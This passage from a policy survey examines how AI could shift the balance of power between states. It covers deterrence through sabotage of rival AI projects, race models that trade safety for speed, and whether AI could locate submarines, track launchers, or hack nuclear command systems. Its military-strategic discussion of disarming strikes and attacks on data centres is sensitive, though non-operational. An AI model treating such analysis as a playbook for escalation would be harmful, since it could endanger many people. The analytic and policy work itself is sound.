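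They distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck an enemy's power grid and other infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the enemy's nuclear deterrent would still work. A "strategic monopoly" would also disable the deterrent, perhaps by revealing where the enemy's submarines are. Only a strategic monopoly would remove the protection in the last row of the table. If B had only subnuclear dominance, A could still make an invasion ruinous for B, but B might take a lot from A by other means.

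Sabotage may seem worthwhile even when war would be far too destructive. Suppose A values the present balance at 5, life under B's dominance at 1 and a nuclear war at −5. If A does nothing, B becomes dominant and A gets 1. If A attempts sabotage with a 50% chance of preserving the balance, it can expect 3, provided that B does not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage is therefore the better choice for A as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 25%. A secure second-strike force that would reliably deter an invasion may not deter a cyberattack on a training run.

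On these figures, critics of MAIM need to show that the sabotage is unlikely to work, or that A thinks B's project is unlikely to bring dominance. If the sabotage has only a 10% chance of working, the acceptable risk falls from 25% to about 6%. It also falls to about 6% if the sabotage is as likely to work as before but A sees only a 30% chance that B's project would bring dominance. If both are true, it falls to about 1%.

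### Would the threat work?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique from RAND. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later collected the main objections and counterarguments, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja and adding some points of his own. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. He suggests that Russia might have even more reason to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

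China would first need to know that an American project had become dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack. The United States could add computing power in many small steps, none alarming by itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a state's military and commercial secrets.

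Delaney replies that China has capable spies, that American AI companies probably cannot keep them out, and that China would have time to notice if AI research sped up over months or years. He also argues that a threat can deter without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. These points are reasonable when applied to watching a laboratory, but predicting how a new system will change the balance of power is much harder, as Delaney acknowledges. A vague line that makes the United States cautious could also lead China to attack too soon. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's AI work with something close to paranoia.

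Even a well-informed attacker might fail. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A government might also move its data centres underground or split a training run among many sites, so that no single attack could end it. Or the leading state could hurry to finish its system before an attack came, and then use it to prevent one. In that case, MAIM would encourage the race it is supposed to stop.

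Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI projects as fairly easy to sabotage, and Delaney gives several reasons to think they could be right for now. Computing power is concentrated in a few large sites. Protecting them would take time and money, and the delay might let China catch up. China could even claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, to deter the United States from using it for military work. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, notes that tight security would probably mean extreme centralisation, leaving a project more exposed to a single military strike.

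Cheap weapons can reach data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026). But Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli campaign against it, not trying to stop an AI project, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether China would attack a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

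An attack of that kind could escalate, because American leaders might see it as a blow to the whole economy, which uses AI facilities for many other purposes, and respond accordingly. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Yet they think either might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The United States took a similar risk in the Cuban missile crisis.

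Delaney describes a ladder of possible attacks, from cyberattacks through deniable sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers and conventional missile strikes to nuclear weapons. He argues that China would probably start at the bottom, which would show that it was serious and leave time for a settlement. The measures that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend serve the same purpose, since an attack on a remote site kills fewer people and rivals are less likely to misread a response they have discussed beforehand. But the United States may dismiss the first steps as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that little followed.

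Delaney puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at about 70%. If China believes this, he sees a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM describes what will happen. This is a rough guide to one informed person's opinion. The three judgments are also less independent than the multiplication implies, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to back down, as Delaney points out.

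MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mazarr observes that under mutual assured destruction neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each being ready to strike first, at a moment that is hard to identify. MAIM also requires its supporters to keep AI facilities vulnerable. Delaney's list of measures for those supporters includes avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in and have less need of missiles. Few governments would readily leave their most valuable technology open to foreign hackers.

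### Making a promise believable

If A attacks because it fears what B will do later, B could try to reassure A. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. First, rivals may learn little from how the United States behaves now about how it would behave once it is far stronger and has much less to fear from other countries. Second, governments change, and even the same people may want more once domination becomes possible.

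A common way to make a promise credible is to arrange a penalty for breaking it. A president might make the promise publicly, for example, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But the penalty may need to be large. In the province example, if B's breakthrough cuts A's chances to 20%, the least that B must concede falls from 4 to 1. B would then gain 3 by breaking a promise to keep A at 4, which is more than three years' yield of the whole province. Foreign anger may not do B nearly that much harm, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if breaking it seemed to benefit the country.

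They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals afterwards. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern an AI model's behaviour. Delaney describes a stronger version, in which the model would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. A rival would also need a way to check that the model had the rule.

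Complete trust may not be necessary, however. A rival might doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would abuse it. Suppose A's leaders give each of these three claims a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is then about 34%, well above the 22% at which they would attack in the province example. If B could lower their estimate that it would abuse its dominance from 70% to 40%, the combined chance would fall to about 20%, and A would wait. Patell and Guest add that a promise may have to hold only until the rival catches up.

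Private companies complicate any such pledge, because American firms lead the development of AI and a government can hardly give assurances about systems it doesn't control. But rivals may not distinguish a company's abilities from its government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

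Mazarr combines restraint with other measures in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would use new capabilities with restraint. They would also watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies harder to disrupt. The promise not to attack would mainly reassure the state that is ahead. The state falling behind needs the other measures more, because it worries about what the leader will do with its advantage.

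Mazarr is confident in this approach because he forecasts that superintelligence will come through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that turning it into real power will often take years. Power would then shift gradually, as in the province example, where a deal was possible every year. He also reports that, as far as outsiders can tell, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. He accepts that either government might act rashly if it came to believe otherwise.

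### Surviving a rival's lead

A state can also reduce its need for promises. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration for their AGI Rideout strategy from the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They recommend building resilience, including by protecting the American AI industry and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons as adversaries develop them. The strategy does not require the United States to win the race or slow anyone down.

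Resilience on either side weakens the case for preventive war. If A strengthens its networks and forces so that its chance of winning after B's breakthrough is 45% instead of 20%, waiting becomes better for A than war, even when war costs only 1. If B disperses and hardens its data centres, a preventive attack is less likely to succeed, so A has less reason to try one. Clark reports that the RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study recommends dispersed, hardened and duplicate data centres for this reason.

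Supporters of MAIM want roughly the reverse, because the owner of a data centre that nobody can sabotage has nothing to fear. Which policy is safer depends largely on whether AI can bring a strategic monopoly. If it can, a hardened project could force rivals to choose between submitting and launching a much larger attack. Otherwise, leaving the project exposed invites needless attacks. Hardening also takes years, and a rival that sees the work begin may conclude that its best chance to strike is before the work is finished.

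Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, divides the ways of averting an attack into three kinds: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. Threats of punishment are the least dependable against sabotage, because the attacker can easily deny responsibility. Rewards could include sharing technology, which would address the cause of the commitment problem by keeping A's chances from falling so far. But B would have to give up part of its lead, and might consider that a large sacrifice to prevent a war it thinks unlikely.

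### Would faster progress be safer?

Most of these proposals try to slow the shift in power or soften its effects. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed the opening paper to the 2025 collection, argues instead that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when governments could easily miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. In her view, a quicker, more open race would give them a clearer shared understanding of the risks, and AGI might later help them predict each other's behaviour.

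Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same volume. He thinks the pace of competition is itself the danger, because it makes careful regulation harder and encourages companies to cut corners. The editors add that competitive pressure might make openness less likely even after AGI arrives.

Kreps's argument works best where ignorance causes the danger. Suppose A's leaders see a 30% chance that B's breakthrough will cut A's odds of winning to 20%. In the province example, they would attack now. If they could learn the truth before the balance shifted, they would find no threat 70% of the time and leave B alone. But if their initial estimate had been 15%, they would have waited, and learning the truth would lead them to attack in the 15% of cases where the breakthrough was real. Clearer information therefore prevents some preventive wars and causes others. Speed adds to the danger because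 a drop in A's power that B could have offset with ten years of concessions may be too large to offset in one year.

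## Race models: trading safety for speed

A state whose rival pulls ahead may skip precautions to speed up its own project, without ever considering an attack. Race models are used to study how much safety each side gives up to finish first when a failure by the winner would harm everyone.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

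Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams are racing, enmity and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. If both took full precautions (a safety level of 1), each would win half the time with an AI that was sure to work, for an expected score of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.8 while the other stayed at 1 would win 68% of the time and score about 0.54. Once the other team made the same cut, the odds would be even again and both would score 0.4. Either team could then raise its score by cutting to 0.7 while the other stayed at 0.8.

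The teams stop cutting precautions at 0.5. Below that level, a team loses more from the extra danger in its own project than it gains by winning more often. Each team scores 0.25, half of what it would score if both took full precautions, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

With n teams that are ignorant of all capabilities, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then counts for more in the race and corner-cutting for less. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

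| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Each of these races is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% at full enmity and 40% at an enmity of 0.5. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

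The percentages depend on an invented scale and are not forecasts. Each team in the model also chooses only once, before the race, and cannot revise its choice after seeing how the race is going.

### Learning how far ahead a rival is

A state learns something about its rival's capability from a public breakthrough, so it matters whether such knowledge really makes states less careful. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023 draft, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager questioned the rule that the best performer always wins. Research involves luck, so in their model a better performance only raises the chance of winning. They call the strength of this link decisiveness. If state A's performance is 0.2 above state B's, A wins about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 98% of the time at 20.

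Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge has two opposite effects. If two states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they discover that they are nearly level, both drop precautions to get ahead. Overall, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The original model is the extreme case, in which even a tiny lead guarantees victory.

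The effect of a public AI breakthrough depends on how AI advances. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. If states can reach AGI by building larger versions of today's models, news that a rival is slightly ahead could be dangerous. That news would matter less if AGI required a discovery that either side might make by chance.

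Secrecy can also lead a state to overestimate its rival and take risks to beat a competitor that has made little progress. American officials were unsure how close Germany was to an atomic bomb when Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable, though some worry remained until the test. Albert Einstein later said he would not have supported the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

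Hostility between states can reverse the effect of a capability gap on risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states choosing whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is very weak, the one behind holds back unless it catches up. A highly hostile state that is behind but fairly capable cuts corners on safety, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. In this model, B's breakthrough is most dangerous when it leaves a hostile A behind but still fairly capable.

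Making a technology safer can also increase the overall danger. Suppose a powerful system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, so both states use a weaker one with a 5% chance. If engineers reduce the powerful system's risk to 15%, the states may switch to it, which would triple the chance of a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation and expect it when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies.

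### Is a race forced?

People who favour racing often say that their country has no choice, because its rival will race anyway. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when this is true. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them reaches AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI.

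Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40. At equal pace, each country has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to 30%. A's expected payoffs are then as follows:

| Shared cost | Neither accelerates | Only A accelerates | Only B accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

With a shared cost of 5, A does better by accelerating, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore accelerate and get 65 each, although they would have got 70 each if neither had accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how supporters of a race see the situation, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

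With a shared cost of 20, A prefers the baseline pace if B does too. In general, racing is forced only if

(0.5 − x) × (W − L) > c

where x is the slower country's chance of coming first, W is the value of winning and L the value of coming second. Here the left side is 0.2 × 60, or 12. A first-mover advantage of 60 is much larger than a cost of 20, yet racing is still not forced, because accelerating improves A's chance of getting that advantage by only 20 percentage points.

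A race can happen anyway. If A is sure that B will accelerate, it prefers 50 to 38 and accelerates too, since B will already have created the shared danger. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do, as in the first-strike game. With these numbers, A should accelerate if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as such a trust dilemma. It argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control, so states that want to survive should prefer to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In the second row of the table, an American programme begun out of fear of a Chinese one could lead China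 to start it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one accelerating country brings the whole shared cost. If the cost were 20 with one country accelerating but 35 with two, A's payoff would be 35 if it joined B's race and 38 if it stayed out. Neither country would then have a reason to race. Abraham and colleagues mention extra danger from a second racer as a possible extension of their model.

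The models also assume that both governments see the same danger. If B's leaders put the shared cost at 5 and A's put it at 20, B accelerates, and A follows because it knows this. One government's optimism about safety is enough to start a race the other did not want. Rendall and colleagues consider such disagreement likely even among people trying to act responsibly.

A race can happen even if AGI is bad for the racers. Only the gap between winning and losing enters the condition above, so subtracting 200 from both prizes would leave the incentive to accelerate unchanged. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar result in a model of companies, where firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

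### A race that lasts for years

Abraham and colleagues also modelled a race in which governments can change their minds, making a series of decisions that ends when AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 5, which would make a single decision a prisoner's dilemma. In each year without AGI, a country earns 3 if neither accelerates, 2 if both do and 4 if it accelerates alone. The two countries agree to go slowly, and each will accelerate permanently if it catches the other cheating.

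If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, keeping the agreement is worth 97 to each country and breaking it is worth 86. If the chance is 50%, breaking it is worth slightly more than keeping it, 74 compared with 73. A breakthrough that made AGI seem much closer could therefore end the agreement, even if the prize and the danger stayed the same, because each country would expect less time in which it could be punished for breaking the agreement before the race ended.

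A threat of punishment also works only if each side can detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs ways to verify what a rival is doing and a shared belief that the danger outweighs the gain from being first. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect monitoring would not save the agreement if the countries knew exactly when the contest would end. Each would cheat in the last year and, because both would foresee this, in every year before it.

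### Adding sabotage

In another RAND model, the United States and China can hold each other back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a single prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but each does better by adopting a policy of sabotage, whatever the other does.

An example with invented numbers shows what this result requires. Suppose each country gets 10 if both cooperate, and sabotage takes 4 from the victim and gives the saboteur 2. A country that sabotages then gets 12 instead of 10 against a cooperative rival, and 8 instead of 6 against a rival that also sabotages. Both therefore choose sabotage and end up with 8. But if retaliation took 3 from the saboteur, sabotaging a cooperative rival would yield 9 instead of 10, and neither country would want to do it. Mazarr's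 doubts about whether states could stop each other's AI projects therefore also apply here.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing new arms that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, which worsen the incentives. In the example, suppose a rival left alone has a 10% chance of building a weapon that would inflict a loss of 50 on the other country. Preventing this is worth 5, enough to make sabotage attractive again despite the losses from retaliation. The possibility of preemptive strikes also makes Root's game less stable.

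Repeated play can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model. Repetition helps when a country can punish cheating later, but a lead that carries over from one round to the next may give a country more reason to act early. The two models give similar results for large shared dangers. When Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse of AI or systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, cooperation to limit the spread of the technology becomes possible.

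### People in an experimental race

These models assume that players weigh risks and rewards correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 online recruits into a simple race. Playing in pairs as rival companies, they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the task. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

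The researchers had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. When a player had just chosen safe development and the two were level, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker and statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

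Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these comparisons in advance, so a new experiment should test them. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides. Still, the result fits the view that a race spreads through imitation. If governments behave similarly, telling them how dangerous AI is may slow them less than showing them that their rival is being careful.

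### Should the leader try to stay ahead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on AI safety seemed "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this view as typical of the case for an arms race. If he is right, a large lead may be the best available protection. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, raising the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, because the leader can slow down and still win.

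That benefit disappears if the leader uses its advantage to go faster. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues against unbridled competition because of how competitive pressure affects companies and regulators in practice, and the leader's own companies are under that pressure too. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They also expect a race to hinder joint US-Chinese safety research and encourage secrecy, which would make the risks harder to debate in public.

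A huge lead might persuade a rival to give up, but Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a moderate lead over a capable and hostile rival could provoke it to gamble. The leader might instead bargain for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the state behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of technological dominance are high, it works only for certain sizes of gap. A breakthrough that widened the gap could therefore make a pact possible or impossible.

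## Technical analysis: AI and nuclear retaliation

A lead in AI would frighten a nuclear-armed rival most if it threatened the rival's ability to retaliate. While that ability lasts, the rival can tolerate being behind. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact. It also argues that if AGI undermines deterrence, states will take large risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike, whoever wins.

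In *Foreign Affairs* and an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, cut the links between the enemy's leaders and those weapons, or shoot down the missiles fired in reply. Destroying all the weapons would require finding submarines at sea and missiles on trucks, which are separate technical problems.

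Missile silos are easier to find because they never move and satellites have photographed them, but only a near-direct hit reliably destroys one. A state can keep its silo-based missiles from being destroyed through launch on warning, a policy of firing them before the attacker's warheads land. The attacker would therefore have to hit nearly everything within about half an hour.

### Locating submarines

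Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic waves, so navies detect submarines mainly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet, and commercial shipping has made the oceans so noisy, that nuclear submarines occasionally collide underwater.

AI might help detect submarines by combining signals that are too faint to use individually. Sonar might pick up a trace of machinery noise, a magnetic sensor the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite the slight wake of a moving submarine. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. Before the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines the United States plans to build was first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once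 expected at the end of that submarine's service. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a forecast.

Specialists on submarines are more doubtful. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off between missing submarines and raising false alarms, particularly when the enemy is jamming sensors and planting decoys. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Chinese and Russian ones mostly stay in "bastions", defended seas near their own coasts, where a hunter would face mines, aircraft and attack submarines. New sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home, so he expects them to do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. He thinks these submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for 20 years or more.

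*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) similarly concludes that a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve detection. He expects the improvement to be gradual.

Underwater drones are the main reason for disagreement. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats drones that can track American missile submarines as inevitable. Such drones are slow and hard to hear, and a submarine that searched for them with active sonar would give away its own position. A drone that followed a submarine out of port would not need to search the ocean for it. But Winter-Levy notes that most underwater drones have limited endurance and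 cannot communicate secretly over long distances, so covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

The targeted state can counter some of these threats fairly quickly by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. New submarines take longer. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher, estimates that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could make the oceans largely transparent in two to four years, while a new submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design. These estimates imply a dangerous interval of one to five years. But they account only for the defender's slowest countermeasure, and decoys or better-guarded bastions could shorten the interval.

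The Soviet Union went through such a period between the 1960s and the 1980s. Its submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, so the American navy often knew where they were. Longer-range missiles later let them stay near home, though the United States apparently still located many of them. According to Winter-Levy, the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with now. Stefanick counts 50 in 2022, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

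### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which hide under netting, beneath bridges or in tunnels and move in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. AI is more obviously useful for finding these trucks, because satellites and aircraft probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and machine learning is good at recognising a known vehicle in a large set of images. States have plenty of pictures to train models on, because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

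The value of an image depends on its age. A truck driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. After three minutes the area is only about 13 square kilometres. Cutting the delay by a factor of ten therefore cuts the area by a factor of a hundred, and with it the number of warheads an attacker would need. But even a perfect image taken at the moment of launch is half an hour old when an intercontinental missile arrives. The defender can also quadruple the area by doubling the truck's speed. Roads and terrain would reduce all these figures.

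Other countermeasures are similarly cheap, and none requires AI as good as the attacker's. A state can hang nets over roads or build dummy launchers, and in a war it might attack the satellites. Pimpale accepts that defenders could provide tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

Launchers are more exposed in peacetime because Russia and China keep them in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most technically feasible kind of attack. Dispersing the launchers would protect them only if warning came early enough.

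Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that new technologies could both threaten and protect a state's ability to retaliate. In combination, these technologies could make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously. They could also help a state deceive its enemy, detect an attack and keep in contact with its forces.

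### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker might block the order to fire rather than destroy the weapons themselves. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear retaliation and the hardest to assess from outside.

AI models are already good at finding flaws in software. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay an enemy's warning systems. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to take over these systems outright. Even a delay of a few minutes could matter during a strike on silos and launchers.

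The attacker could not test the malicious code on the real network without risking discovery, and a defender who found it might think a nuclear attack was starting. A practice copy of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it, and these are some of the world's most secret systems. Many of these networks also have no connection to the internet, although Stuxnet reached isolated computers in Iran. The defender can also use AI to find and repair flaws. Pimpale thinks that cheap projects such as laying extra cables could soon protect communications with silos.

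Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia has the "dead hand" system, also known as Perimeter. Winter-Levy says it is designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale says that, as far as is known, it only transfers authority to officers in a bunker. He cites a retired Soviet officer who said planners briefly considered full automation but rejected it because of the risk of accidental war.

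### Missile defence

A state whose first strike missed some of its enemy's nuclear weapons would have to shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation. Its defences would have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve predictions of where a missile is heading and help distinguish warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors.

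An algorithm that recognises decoys needs reliable examples, and rivals have good reason to hide theirs or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile-defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Rivals would see such a system being built over several years and could prepare more decoys, missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or weapons that arrive by sea.

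### What 5% of an arsenal means

A strike that destroyed 95% of an enemy's nuclear weapons would be an extraordinary technical success. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in 2025 and possibly 1,000 by 2030. If 5% survived, China would still have about 30 warheads from an arsenal of 600, or 50 from an arsenal of 1,000.

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. Suppose the defence spreads its shots as evenly as possible over the incoming objects, and that one miss does not make another more likely. The expected results are as follows:

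| Warheads before the strike | Share that survives | Surviving warheads | Number that get past 44 interceptors | Number that get past if each has one perfect decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| 600 | 1% | 6 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 26 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | fewer than 1 | 2 |

Ten warheads could destroy ten cities. The calculation overstates China's retaliation by assuming that it could launch every surviving warhead, but it may also overstate how well the interceptors would perform against a real attack. The 1% rows show why Pimpale considers missile defence essential to a disarming strike. Even today's small system might intercept a handful of surviving warheads, so the strike would not need to destroy every warhead.

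A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the percentage of warheads destroyed changes in large steps. Suppose a state has eight missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all eight is only 66%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each. In reality the outcomes would not be independent, because a decoy that fooled the attacker's sensors once would probably fool them again. This makes complete success more likely than calculated here, but it also makes it more likely that several submarines survive.

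Strategists disagree about whether a disarming strike that only partly succeeds is worth anything. Most academics who study deterrence think it is not, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. American governments have long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Leaders who accept this view could be tempted by an AI system much less capable than one that guaranteed a complete disarming strike.

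### Could a large lead change the answer?

In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his essay in Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues for confidence in nuclear retaliation because a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance that they all worked would be 37%. Backup systems would improve some of the odds but also add equipment that could fail.

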